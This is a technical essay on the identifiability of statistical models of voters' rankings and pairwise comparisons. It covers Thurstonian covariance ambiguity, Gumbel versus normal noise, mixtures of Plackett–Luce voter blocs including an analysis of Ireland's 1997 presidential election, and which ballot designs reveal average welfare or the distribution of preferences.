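Suppose we add dᵢ + dⱼ to the entry of Σ in row i and column j, where d is any list of numbers, one for each alternative. In matrix notation, Σ becomes Σ + d1ᵀ + 1dᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. The two variances in the formula rise by 2dᵢ and 2dⱼ, and the covariance term falls by 2(dᵢ + dⱼ), so the changes cancel.

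For example, let Σ be the identity matrix, so that alternatives a, b and c have independent noise with variance 1, and let d = (0.5, 0, −0.25). The new matrix is:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 |
| c | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

The difference between a and b has variance 2 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 2. For a and c it is 2 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 2, and for b and c it is 1 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2. Under the identity matrix, every difference also has variance 1 + 1 = 2. The covariances between the differences also match, so with normal noise and the same mean utilities, the two matrices give every ranking the same probability.

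The three alternatives divide opinion equally under the first matrix, but under the second, a is the most divisive, with four times the variance of c. With d = (−0.25, 0, 0.5), c would be the most divisive. The council cannot determine which of these is true from rankings alone, however many it collects.

The zero is also arbitrary for each individual voter. Suppose each voter adds a private constant Z to all three perceived utilities, as she might if she felt cheerful about everything the council proposes. Her ranking stays the same. If Z has variance 1 and covariances of 0, −0.5 and −0.75 with the original utilities of a, b and c, the covariance matrix of the utilities changes from the identity to the one in the table.

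Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, sorts covariance matrices into *equivalence classes*, whose members all predict the same rankings. The paper works out the full classes for two of Thurstone's special cases: Case V, in which the noise is independent with equal variances, and Case III, in which it is independent but the variances may differ. Tsai (2003), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment*, extends the approach to studies in which every person judges every pair. In such studies a person's answers can be circular, so the model has an additional error for each pair. Tsai's rule is that Σ can change to

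cΣ + d1ᵀ + 1dᵀ

for any positive number c, if the variances of the pair errors also change by the factor c and the mean utilities by √c. The new matrix must still be a valid covariance matrix. The number c is the choice of unit, and d is the ambiguity in the example above.

Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt applied the rule to the four career areas. Case V fitted the rankings adequately, which suggests that a student's liking for one area is independent of her liking for another. Taking c = 2 and d = (−0.2, 0.5, −0.2, 0.6), they obtained a covariance matrix with variances of 1.6, 3, 1.6 and 3.2 and no zero covariances, which fits equally well. They therefore withdrew the conclusion that the preferences are independent and claimed only that the data are consistent with independence.

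Ballots can, however, rule out independence. When 294 Spanish students compared seven small cars in pairs, the models with independent preferences fitted badly, while a model with an unrestricted covariance matrix fitted well. Assuming independence therefore restricts what the model can predict, which a normalisation does not. A good fit would not establish independence, because other members of the equivalence class would fit too, but a bad fit means that no independent model is right, at least within the Thurstone family.

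Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, count the conventions that the unrestricted model needs. With n alternatives there are n + 2. One fixes the zero of the mean utilities, n fix the numbers in d, and one fixes the unit. Their own choice sets one mean to 0 and all n variances to 1, which turns the covariance matrix into a matrix of correlations. It then requires the correlations with the first alternative to add up to 1. The last requirement has no basis in psychology. Replacing it with another changes every correlation ρ to

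cρ + (1 − c)

with no effect on the fit.

In their example, 96 female students saw pairs of celebrities, drawn from three former first ladies and three athletes, and chose the one they would rather talk with for an hour. The first solution gave a correlation of −0.37 between preferences for Hillary Clinton and Nancy Reagan. The researchers expected a strong negative relationship, so they raised c to 1.10, the largest value that gives a valid matrix, and the correlation became −0.51. Clinton had no statistically significant correlation with anyone in the first solution, but had one with the tennis player Jennifer Capriati after the change.

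With c = 0.5, the same formula gives a correlation of about +0.3 between Clinton and Reagan, so even the sign depends on the convention. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández present the transformation as a way to find solutions that agree better with theory. An analyst who uses it this way can't then cite the resulting correlation as evidence for the theory.

The order of the mean utilities is the same throughout the equivalence class, and Clinton comes first in both solutions. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt point out that the variances of the differences are unique up to a common multiplier, so we can tell from ballots whether people disagree more about a versus b than about a versus c. Ameli and colleagues use such dissimilarities to group chatbots because the covariances are not unique. A council worried about division can therefore ask how divisive a choice between two plans would be, but not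 how divisive one plan is by itself.

### Gumbel or normal noise

With two alternatives, nobody can distinguish the Gumbel noise of the Plackett–Luce model from the normal noise of the Thurstone model, because each model can match any split of the vote by adjusting the gap between the two mean utilities. With three alternatives, their predictions differ. Suppose that 80% of voters choose a over b and 80% choose b over c. In the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Plackett–Luce model for pairs, the odds multiply, so the odds of a over c are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94.1%. In the Thurstone model with equal variances, each 80% majority corresponds to a gap of 0.84 standard deviations of the noise difference, so a is 1.68 standard deviations above c and the predicted share is 95.4%.

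The two predictions differ by only 1.3 percentage points. Making this gap twice its standard error would require roughly 2,000 voters for each pair. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* notes that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

*Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) gives the general theory for noise that is independent and identically distributed across alternatives. Choices can identify at most the type of the distribution, such as normal or Gumbel, not its mean or variance. Pairwise comparisons identify even less, because they depend only on the distribution of the difference between two noise terms. Gumbel noise and its mirror image have the same difference distribution, so pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish them.

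Yellott's earlier paper, *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977), shows that Gumbel noise is the only kind that agrees with Luce's axiom when people choose among three alternatives. For all the familiar distributions, choices from three alternatives and from each pair among them are enough to identify the type of noise. There are contrived exceptions, and *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* proves that, for any n, there are two types of noise that agree on all choices from n alternatives but not on all choices from n + 1.

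Yellott proves that full rankings distinguish no more types of noise than single choices do, even though four alternatives have 24 rankings and only four possible first choices. If two types of noise predict the same choices from every subset of the alternatives, they also predict the same rankings.

Gumbel noise is skewed, so the Plackett–Luce model can assign a ranking different probabilities depending on whether voters fill in the ballot from their favourite down or from their least favourite up. With strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a, b and c, the ranking a, c, b has probability 0.200 if voters work from the top and 0.230 if they work from the bottom, even when every pair keeps the same majority. Normal noise is symmetric, so the probability is the same in both directions.

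In a computer search, Yellott found that the discrepancy never exceeds 0.05 with three alternatives, and considered this practically impossible to detect in an experiment. An election may have enough ballots to detect it, since a 20% share of 10,000 ballots has a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise on real rankings. One dataset came from an election with 280 voters and 15 candidates, in which voters could leave candidates unranked. The other contained 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The researchers repeatedly drew small random samples of ballots, fitted a Plackett–Luce model and a model with normal noise to each sample, and compared the models by four criteria. The first two were the log-likelihood of the sample and the log-likelihood of 100 randomly chosen ballots not used for fitting. The other two,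 AIC and BIC, penalise a model for each extra parameter, and BIC does so more heavily unless the sample is very small. The table shows the normal model's average advantage, with standard deviations in brackets. The signs for AIC and BIC are reversed so that positive numbers always favour the normal model.

| Criterion | Sushi, 10 ballots | Election, 10 ballots | Sushi, 50 ballots | Election, 50 ballots |
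|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 8.8 (4.2) | 9.4 (10.6) | 22.6 (6.3) | 44.8 (15.8) |
| Log-likelihood of new ballots | −56.1 (89.5) | 91.3 (103.8) | 40.1 (5.1) | 87.4 (30.5) |
| AIC | 7.6 (8.4) | 8.8 (21.2) | 35.2 (12.6) | 79.6 (31.6) |
| BIC | −5.4 (8.4) | −4.2 (21.2) | 6.1 (12.6) | 50.5 (31.6) |

With ten ballots, the results varied too much to favour either model. With 50, the normal model was better at the 95% confidence level by every criterion except BIC. The AIC figures probably favour it too much. They include a penalty of only 10 for its extra parameters, but the BIC figures imply that it has ten of these, for which the usual AIC penalty is 20. With a penalty of 20, the normal model would still be ahead on AIC with 50 ballots but slightly behind with ten.

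The normal model's better predictions for new ballots may come from the shape of its noise, from its unequal variances or from both, because it could fit a separate variance for each alternative and the Plackett–Luce model could not. The comparison therefore does not show that normal noise is more realistic than Gumbel noise. A fair test of shape would use equal variances across alternatives in both models, or let them vary in both. Ameli and colleagues give the opposite advice for paired comparisons, saying that analysts usually prefer the logistic distribution to the normal, partly because its heavier tails fit real data better.

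The separate variances also depend on the normal model's assumption that the noise is independent, which makes every covariance 0. Adding dᵢ + dⱼ to each covariance keeps it at 0 only if dᵢ + dⱼ = 0 for every pair. With three or more alternatives, this forces every d to be 0, which removes the ambiguity in the variances. An analyst who used the fitted variances to name the most divisive sushi would be relying on independence, which they cannot confirm from the rankings.

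If all voters share the same utilities, the choice between Gumbel and normal noise hardly matters for finding the winner. It can matter when the group adds up the strength of different voters' preferences. Suppose one voter chooses x over y with probability 0.99, two others choose y with probability 0.9 each, and all three have the same noise. With Gumbel noise, the first voter's utility gap is 4.60 and the other two add up to 4.39, so x has the higher average welfare. With normal noise, the figures are 2.33 and 2.56, so y has the higher average. Both kinds of noise fit these voters' choices perfectly, because each voter compares only two alternatives.

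## Allowing for blocs of voters who disagree

In a town divided between a library and a swimming pool, a Plackett–Luce model with one set of strengths describes an average voter who may not exist. A *mixture model* divides the electorate into k blocs, each with its own strengths. If αᵣ is the share of voters in bloc r and γ⁽ʳ⁾ is that bloc's list of strengths, then

Pr(ballot) = α₁ Pr(ballot | γ⁽¹⁾) + … + αₖ Pr(ballot | γ⁽ᵏ⁾)

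Each probability on the right comes from the Plackett–Luce formula. The shares add up to 1, as do the strengths within each bloc, so with m alternatives the model has km − 1 free parameters. The analyst sees the ballots but not which bloc each voter belongs to.

Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2018), in *Mixtures of Experts Models*, distinguish three ways in which a mixture can fail to be identifiable. Two concern only how the same electorate is described. The analyst can list the same blocs in a different order, or can fit too many blocs, so that one may be empty or two may be identical. Zhao and colleagues (2016) remove both problems by merging identical blocs, dropping empty ones and ignoring the order. The third problem is serious because two electorates made up of different blocs may give every possible ballot the same probability.

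### Two electorates with the same ballots

Suppose a town ranks three plans, a, b and c. In electorate A, 76.8% of voters have strengths of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, so they mildly prefer b and c to a. The other 23.2% have strengths of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, so they strongly prefer a. In electorate B, 19.0% of voters have strengths of 0.01, 0.495 and 0.495, so they strongly prefer b and c to a. The other 81.0% have strengths of 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275, so they mildly prefer a to b and c.

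Every bloc is indifferent between b and c. If a has strength e, then under the Plackett–Luce formula a ranks first with probability e, second with probability 2e(1 − e)/(1 + e), and third with probability (1 − e)²/(1 + e).

| Voters | Strength of a | a first | a second | a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76.8% of A | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 23.2% of A | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.214 | 0.036 |
| All of A | | 0.366 | 0.280 | 0.354 |
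| 19.0% of B | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.970 |
| 81.0% of B | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.341 | 0.209 |
| All of B | | 0.366 | 0.280 | 0.354 |

Since b and c are interchangeable, each of these totals divides equally between two rankings. In both electorates, the rankings (a, b, c) and (a, c, b) each have probability 0.183, (b, a, c) and (c, a, b) each have probability 0.140, and (b, c, a) and (c, b, a) each have probability 0.177. The match is exact if the shares are not rounded.

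The two electorates call for different decisions. On a common noise scale, a voter's utility gap between a and b is the logarithm of the ratio of their strengths. The average gap in A is

0.7676 × (−0.4055) + 0.2324 × 1.7918 = +0.105

and in B it is

0.1905 × (−3.9020) + 0.8095 × 0.4925 = −0.345

The gap between a and c is the same. Plan a therefore has the highest average welfare in A, where the few who love it outweigh the many who mildly dislike it, and the lowest in B, where the few who detest it outweigh the many who mildly support it. A council that sides with the larger bloc would instead reject a in A and favor it in B.

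| Aim | Choice in A | Choice in B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | a | b or c |
| Favourite of the larger bloc | b or c | a |
| Borda winner | a | a |

In both electorates, the Borda score is 0.506 for a and 0.497 for each of the others. If the council wants the highest average welfare and follows Borda's rule, it loses nothing in A and 0.345 units per voter in B. Always choosing b would lose 0.105 units in A and nothing in B. Even a council that assumes a common noise scale cannot tell from the ballots which loss it faces.

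We can see why the ballots agree by plotting every possible bloc as a point, with the probability that a comes first on the horizontal axis and the probability that it comes last on the vertical axis. As the strength of a rises from 0 to 1, the point moves down a bowl-shaped curve from (0, 1) to (1, 0). An electorate with two blocs lies on the straight line between their points, closer to the larger bloc. The town's ballots correspond to the point (0.366, 0.354), which lies inside the bowl. Many straight lines through this point meet the curve at two places, and each line gives a different pair of blocs. A and B are two of these pairs.

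At one extreme, *a*'s strength among its opponents approaches 0 while their share of the electorate approaches 18%, and its average disadvantage grows without limit. At the other, *a*'s strength among its supporters approaches 1 while their share approaches 12%, and its average advantage grows without limit. The town's ballots are therefore compatible with any average advantage for *a*, positive or negative.

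### How many blocs full rankings can reveal

The same problem arises for any k ≥ 2 when there are 2k − 1 or fewer alternatives, the limit from Zhao and colleagues mentioned earlier. In their proof, they start with 2k different lists of strengths and put the m! ballot probabilities for each list in a column of a table. They then look for weights, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of the columns zero in every row. Each column adds up to 1, so the weights must add up to zero. Moving the columns with negative weights to the other side of the equation and dividing both sides by the sum of the positive weights turns each side into a mixture whose shares add up to 1. The two mixtures give every ballot the same probability.

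Such weights must exist if the table has fewer independent rows than columns. The proof ensures this by using lists in which every alternative except a has the same strength. The probability of a ballot then depends only on the position of a, so at most m rows are independent. When m = 2k − 1, this maximum is one fewer than the number of columns.

The weights might still put one bloc on one side and 2k − 1 on the other, which would prove nothing about mixtures of k blocs. Zhao and colleagues rule this out with an explicit formula. If eᵣ is the strength of a in list r, the weight of that list is

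βᵣ = Π (p·eᵣ + 2k − 2 − p) / Π (eᵣ − e_q)

The numerator's product runs over p from 1 to 2k − 3, and the denominator's runs over all the other lists q. The numerator is always positive. If the lists are sorted by increasing eᵣ, the denominators alternate in sign, so each side gets exactly k blocs.

With two blocs, the numerator is eᵣ + 1. For strengths of 0.01, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.75, the weights are −12.92, 52.08, −54.92 and 15.77. Dividing the positive weights by their sum gives the shares in electorate A, and dividing the absolute values of the negative weights by their sum gives the shares in electorate B. Any four different strengths between 0 and 1 would produce another such pair of electorates.

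The proof shows that ballots cannot identify some special electorates, in which every bloc is indifferent among all the alternatives but one. It does not establish how common the problem is. For two blocs and three alternatives, counting unknowns does not answer that question either, because the model has five free parameters and the six rankings have the same number of free probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a mixture of two blocs is always identifiable when there are at least four alternatives. They show that any four different lists of strengths give linearly independent columns, so two different mixtures cannot produce the same distribution over rankings. In the simplest case, a linear dependence would require four different strengths of alternative *a* to be roots of a cubic polynomial, which has at most three roots. They conjecture that 2*k* alternatives are also enough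 for *k* blocs when *k* is three or more. This was still an open question in 2019, according to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*.

More is known if we allow rare exceptions. A model is *generically identifiable* if the parameter values that the data cannot identify have Lebesgue measure zero, in the definition of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*. A set of measure zero has no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. With at least six alternatives, Zhao and colleagues find that a mixture of k blocs is generically identifiable if

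k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!

where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. With eight alternatives, the limit is 3! = 6 blocs.

| Alternatives | Not identifiable with | Generically identifiable with |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 or more blocs | No guarantee |
| 4 or 5 | 3 or more | 2 blocs (without exceptions) |
| 6 or 7 | 4 or more | Up to 2 (without exceptions) |
| 8 or 9 | 5 or more | Up to 6 |
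| 10 or 11 | 6 or more | Up to 24 |

The columns overlap when there are eight or more alternatives. With eight alternatives, a model with five blocs is generically identifiable but not identifiable, because there are exceptions and they have measure zero.

The proof divides the alternatives into three groups, for example of sizes three, three and two. Within a bloc, the noise is independent, so how a voter orders one group is independent of how she orders another. In the whole electorate the orders may be correlated, but only because they all depend on the voter's bloc. A theorem of Allman, Matias and Rhodes on three-way tables implies that these correlations almost always determine the size of each bloc and how its members order each group.

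This leaves a gap in the 2016 proof, because adding the same number to the utilities of all the alternatives in one group does not affect the order within any group. Zhao, Villamil and Xia (2018), in *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models*, faced the same problem with other kinds of noise. They divide the alternatives into groups in a second way, repeat the argument, and match the blocs from the two rounds by size, since two blocs almost never have exactly the same size. The second grouping connects alternatives that the first one separated, and the same step can complete the proof for Plackett–Luce.

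Zhang and colleagues reach the result for two blocs with a different method. They write the model as a system of polynomial equations whose unknowns are the strengths and shares. Under certain conditions, the number of solutions is the same for almost all parameter values. They therefore need only one suitable example whose solution is unique apart from the order of the blocs, and they find it with algebra software.

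### Normal noise and Mallows blocs

Zhao and colleagues (2018) prove that with normal noise, or any other symmetric noise, a mixture of k blocs is also not identifiable when m ≤ 2k − 1. The 2016 proof relies on the explicit Plackett–Luce formula for ballot probabilities. Random utility models in general have no such formula, so the new proof avoids calculating these probabilities. It pairs each bloc with one whose utilities have the opposite sign. This requires symmetric noise, so the proof does not cover Plackett–Luce blocs, whose Gumbel noise is skewed.

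For example, suppose that the noise is normal with variance 1 for each of three plans. In one electorate, 35% of voters place a 3 units above b and c, and 65% place it 1 unit below. In the other, 35% place it 3 units below, and 65% place it 1 unit above. A voter who places a x units above the rest ranks it first more often than last, by a margin of

2Φ(x/√2) − 1

which is 0.966 for x = 3 and 0.520 for x = 1. Since 0.35 × 0.966 and 0.65 × 0.520 are both 0.338, supporters and opponents balance in each electorate, and a comes first exactly as often as last. A voter and her mirror image are equally likely to rank a second, so the two electorates predict identical ballots. Borda's rule gives a three-way tie. But the average advantage of a is 0.35 × 3 − 0.65 × 1 = +0.40 in the first electorate and −0.40 in the second.

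For noise that can take any real value, including normal and Gumbel noise, Zhao and colleagues (2018) prove that k blocs are generically identifiable if there are at least 4k − 2 alternatives and no fewer than six. This result requires 14 alternatives for four blocs, while the Plackett–Luce result requires eight. The proof uses only the order within pairs of alternatives, which may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that the true threshold for identifiability is 2k alternatives.

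Blocs that follow the Mallows model are easier to identify in one respect, because each has a central ranking and there are only m! possible centres, whereas Plackett–Luce strengths vary continuously. Each pair that a ballot orders differently from the centre multiplies the ballot's probability by a factor φ. If φ is known and the same for every bloc, the ballots determine the share of voters behind every possible centre, however many blocs there are. This follows from a result of Zagier, used in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (2020), that the matrix of ballot probabilities, with a row for every possible ballot and a column for every possible centre, is invertible.

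Knowing φ matters because the same vote shares can fit different sets of blocs. With two alternatives, a 62.5% majority for a fits a single bloc that prefers a and has φ = 0.6, because 1/(1 + 0.6) = 0.625. It also fits two opposed blocs, of 62.5% and 37.5%, whose members almost never make mistakes.

With more alternatives, the ballots can also help determine φ. Zhang and colleagues report that Awasthi and colleagues proved uniqueness for two Mallows blocs, and that Liu and Moitra extended the result to any fixed number of blocs. The theorem in *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* (2018) requires the mixtures to satisfy a non-degeneracy condition. A council could use such results to find its blocs and their preferred rankings, but not to compare average welfare, because Mallows blocs have no utilities.

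### Four blocs in an Irish election

Gormley and Murphy (2008), in *Exploring Voting Blocs Within the Irish Electorate*, looked for blocs in Ireland's presidential election of 1997, in which voters could rank up to five candidates. The data came from seven opinion polls and an exit poll of 2,498 voters. For the exit poll, Gormley and Murphy reported a mixture of four Plackett–Luce blocs with these strengths:

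| Share of voters | Banotti | McAleese | Nally | Roche | Scallon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 27% | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 36% | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 14% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

They interpreted the blocs in terms of the candidates' personalities and ideology. Mary Banotti and Mary McAleese each had a loyal bloc, the largest bloc liked both but preferred McAleese, and the smallest favoured the conservative Rosemary Scallon.

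Zhao and colleagues objected that a mixture of four blocs is not identifiable with five candidates. Their generic identifiability result does not cover this case because it requires at least six candidates. A different set of blocs might therefore have the same likelihood, so they asked for a justification that the published blocs were unique.

No general theorem guarantees uniqueness here, as the objection says. Incomplete ballots do not help either, because a voter's top few choices contain no more information than her full ranking, unless where she stops ranking depends on her bloc. An analyst who reports four blocs from such data therefore has to check separately that they are unique, as part of fitting the model.

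However, Zhao and colleagues did not produce a second set of blocs that fits the exit poll equally well, and they left open whether one exists. Their theorem shows only that some mixtures of four blocs have an equivalent. The proof uses blocs that are indifferent among all candidates but one, and none of the fitted blocs is like this. The largest, for instance, gives McAleese more than twice the strength of Banotti, and Banotti at least three times the strength of anyone else. Counting parameters gives no reason to expect a second set either, since four blocs and five candidates require 19 free parameters, while full rankings of five candidates provide 119 free probabilities. The published blocs may well be unique, but neither the theorem nor the parameter count proves it.

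The number of blocs also depends on the model. For a poll on 2 October, four weeks before the election, Gormley and Murphy found only two blocs. One, with 40% of voters, was a "noise" bloc in which they had fixed every candidate's strength at 0.20. They analysed the same poll again in *A Mixture of Experts Model for Rank Data* (2008), allowing a voter's age and satisfaction with the government to affect her likely bloc. The best model now had four blocs, and many voters from the noise bloc were in a conservative one. A party planning its campaign would draw very different conclusions from the two analyses. The two models make different assumptions and use different data, so this difference is not a failure of identifiability.

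Information about voters can still help with identifiability. In the example with three plans, suppose that young and old voters belong to the same two blocs in different proportions. Each age group's ballots then give a different point on the straight line between the blocs. These two points determine the line, which meets the curve at only two places, so the analyst can find both blocs. This works only if age affects which bloc voters belong to, not what each bloc's members want. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter warn that little is known in general about when such models are identifiable.

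The election result did not depend on identifying the blocs. McAleese received 45% of first preferences and won by 706,259 votes to 497,516 after votes from eliminated candidates were transferred. Only someone who wanted to explain the vote, or to divide something between the blocs, needed to know what they were.

### Whether generic identifiability is enough

Zhao and colleagues suggest that users of a generically identifiable mixture may not need to worry much in practice. Zhang and colleagues call the exceptions pathological special cases that one might assume away. If the strengths and shares were random draws from a continuous distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero.

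Unlike randomly drawn parameters, real ones may be exactly equal. A bloc may be indifferent between two nearly identical plans, or an analyst may impose an equality, as Gormley and Murphy did when they gave every candidate in the noise bloc the same strength. Electorates in which some bloc is indifferent between two alternatives have measure zero, so a generic identifiability theorem would hold even if identifiability failed for all of them. An analyst who builds such an equality into the model therefore needs a new proof for the restricted model.

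Finite samples create a second difficulty, even for models that are identifiable without exception. Suppose electorates A and B also rank a hopeless fourth plan, d. With four alternatives, a mixture of two blocs is always identifiable. But adding d does not change how any bloc orders a, b and c, so each ordering of those three plans is still equally common in both electorates. Only the position of d can distinguish them. Suppose the strengths of d are so low that it avoids last place on only one ballot in a thousand in either electorate. A sample of 2,498 ballots, the size of the Irish exit poll, would then contain two or three on which d is not last. Plan a would still have the higher average welfare in A and the lower in B, but the town would have almost no evidence about which electorate it was.

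Blocs that resemble each other are also hard to tell apart. Suppose there are two equally large blocs and four plans, a, b, c and d. In one bloc, a beats b with probability 0.5 + ε, and c beats d with the same probability. In the other, both probabilities are 0.5 − ε. The evidence for separate blocs is that voters who put a above b are more likely to put c above d. The share of ballots that either put a above b and c above d, or reverse both, is 0.5 + 2ε², compared with 0.5 if there were only one bloc with even odds. The group needs about 1/(4ε⁴) ballots for this difference to be twice its standard error.

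| ε | Ballots on which the answers match | Ballots needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 58% | 156 |
| 0.10 | 52% | 2,500 |
| 0.05 | 50.5% | 40,000 |

Halving the difference between the blocs multiplies the number of ballots needed by 16. These numbers apply only to detecting the blocs by this one comparison. Estimating their sizes and strengths would generally take more ballots.

Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter illustrate how the amount of information from each person matters. They simulated two datasets of 500 yes-or-no trials each, drawn from two groups whose members succeeded with probabilities 0.27 and 0.82. One dataset had 250 people with two trials each, which is too few to identify the groups, and the other had 100 people with five each, which is enough. With five trials per person, the estimates clustered around the true probabilities, but with two they spread out along a curve of pairs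 that fitted about equally well. An identifiable mixture that is close to a non-identifiable one can produce similarly spread-out estimates until the sample is very large.

A proof of identifiability may not provide a useful guarantee for finite samples. For Mallows blocs with different centres and a common φ, *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* proves that one can give every ballot a score between −1 and 1 so that the average score is zero in every bloc but one. With five alternatives, two blocs and φ = 0.5, the average in the remaining bloc is guaranteed only to be at least about 7 in 100 million. Measuring an average that small would take on the order of 10¹⁴ ballots. The bound is enough to prove identifiability, but the true average may be far larger, and the paper presents the bound as a first step towards much stronger ones.

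Typical electorates may be much easier to estimate. Zhao and colleagues (2016) simulated electorates with two Plackett–Luce blocs and four alternatives, drawing the shares and strengths at random, and generated up to 45,000 rankings from each. Their average estimation error fell towards zero as the number of rankings grew. But random draws seldom land close to an exception, so this average is weak evidence about electorates near one.

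How much this matters depends on the decision. If two blocs are nearly alike, the ballots give little information about their relative sizes, but average welfare is nearly the same whatever those sizes are, so a council that wants the best plan on average can tolerate the uncertainty. The uncertainty is a problem when two electorates with very different blocs would produce almost the same ballots but have different best plans, as A and B do with a hopeless fourth plan. A theorem about generic identifiability does not rule out such a pair, so the council has to search for one among the parameter values that fit its own ballots almost equally well.

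## Choosing ballots that reveal enough

If two different electorates would produce the same distribution of ballots, collecting more ballots of the same kind cannot tell them apart, but a different kind of ballot sometimes can. Many voters are unwilling or unable to rank every option, so a group that knows what it wants to learn can look for the ballot that identifies it while asking the least of voters. The choice depends partly on the model, because strong assumptions about voters can make up for sparse data.

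### One comparison per voter

The least informative ballot is a single anonymous comparison, in which each voter chooses between two alternatives and the analyst sees only the totals. An even split may mean that all voters are indifferent or that half strongly prefer each alternative.

This matters to a group that cares about fairness. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives an example with two options. Plan a gives everybody a utility of 2, while plan b gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Average welfare is the same, but Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, is higher for the equal outcome. For one resident from each half, it is 2 × 2 = 4 under a and 3 × 1 = 3 under b. If the two plans' utilities are swapped, half the residents still prefer each plan by one unit, so the ballots look the same, but b is now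 the fairer plan.

Vote shares don't reliably reveal average welfare either. If F is the function that turns a voter's utility gap into her probability of choosing a, the vote share for a is the average of F over all voters. Halpern and colleagues explain that this share determines the average gap only if F is a straight line. The logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model flattens at the ends. A voter whose gap grows from 3 to 6 becomes only slightly more likely to choose a (99.8% instead of 95.3%), so her stronger preference barely changes the vote share. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also concludes that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal average utility.

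Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per voter is enough to maximise average welfare. Their model makes strong assumptions. Every alternative has known features, such as the money a plan spends on parks and on buses. Each voter has a weight for every feature, and her utility for an alternative is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for it. The squares of each voter's weights add up to 1, and voters make no errors.

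We can see why this works by supposing each voter compares two plans whose difference in features, x, points in a random direction. The analyst records x if the voter prefers the first plan and −x if the voter prefers the second. By symmetry, the expected record for a voter with weights θ points in the same direction as θ, and its length is the same for every voter. The average record across the electorate is therefore proportional to the average weights, which is enough to rank plans by average welfare.

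This is consistent with the negative results, which apply to a vote between two fixed alternatives. Here the town has to ask about many plans, including hypothetical ones, and know which features matter. It also has to accept that all voters care equally overall. Like a common noise scale, the requirement that squared weights add up to 1 settles by assumption how to compare Ann's preferences with Ben's.

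### Two comparisons per voter

Even in this model, single comparisons do not reveal how opinions are distributed. Suppose half the residents of one town want more spending on parks and half want less, and nobody cares about buses. A second town is divided in the same way over buses, and nobody there cares about parks. In both towns, residents split evenly between any two plans that differ in both features.

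An analyst can tell the towns apart by asking each resident two questions. The first is whether she would accept a plan with much more money for parks and slightly more for buses. The second is whether she would accept much more for parks and slightly less for buses. Everyone in the first town gives the same answer to both questions, while everyone in the second town changes her answer. Each question still splits both towns 50–50, so the analyst has to know which answers came from the same person.

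Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per voter identify the entire distribution of weights. Two comparisons are enough to learn k moments of the distribution (averages of products of up to k weights) for any k, though they had expected to need k comparisons per voter. For a given moment, the number of voters needed grows only polynomially with the number of features and the desired accuracy.

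With two features, both results can be pictured on a circle. Each voter is a point on the circle, and a comparison cuts it in half. Turning the cut slightly moves a thin slice of voters out of the "yes" half and the opposite slice into it. The totals show only the difference between the two slices, so equal numbers of voters in opposite slices cancel out. But the voters who switch from yes to no are all in one slice, and those who switch from no to yes are all in the other, so linked answers let us count each slice separately. Repeating this all the way round the circle gives the whole distribution of voters.

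Single comparisons would therefore be enough if no voter could be another's opposite. This holds for choices between lotteries with money prizes, because everyone prefers more money to less. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, gives a short proof of a result by Gul and Pesendorfer. Lin sets each person's utility to 0 for the smallest prize and 1 for the largest. The shares of people who choose a fixed lottery over various nearby ones then give the distribution of every weighted sum of the other prizes' utilities. These distributions determine the joint distribution of those utilities.

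A town could use the same idea with taxes. If 70% of one random group would accept plan a at a charge of €10, and 55% of another would accept it at €20, then about 15% of residents value the plan at between €10 and €20. If people answer without error, asking about enough different charges reveals the whole distribution of values in euros. Such results can fail when the assumptions about preferences change. Lin shows that uniqueness still holds under a standard model in which people also dislike disappointment. Under weighted expected utility, another common generalisation, it holds with three prizes but fails with four or more.

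The two-comparison theorem also depends on the freedom to mix features in one question. Suppose a town is considering a library, a pool and a car park, and asks each resident about two of them separately. In one electorate, every resident wants either exactly one of the projects or all three. In another, every resident wants either exactly two or none. If the four possible combinations are equally common in each electorate, a quarter of residents in each will give each possible pair of answers to any two questions, so the town can't tell the electorates apart. Asking residents whether they would accept all three projects as a package does distinguish them. If each project is worth +1 to a resident who wants it and −1 to one who doesn't, a quarter of the first electorate would accept the package, compared with three quarters of the second.

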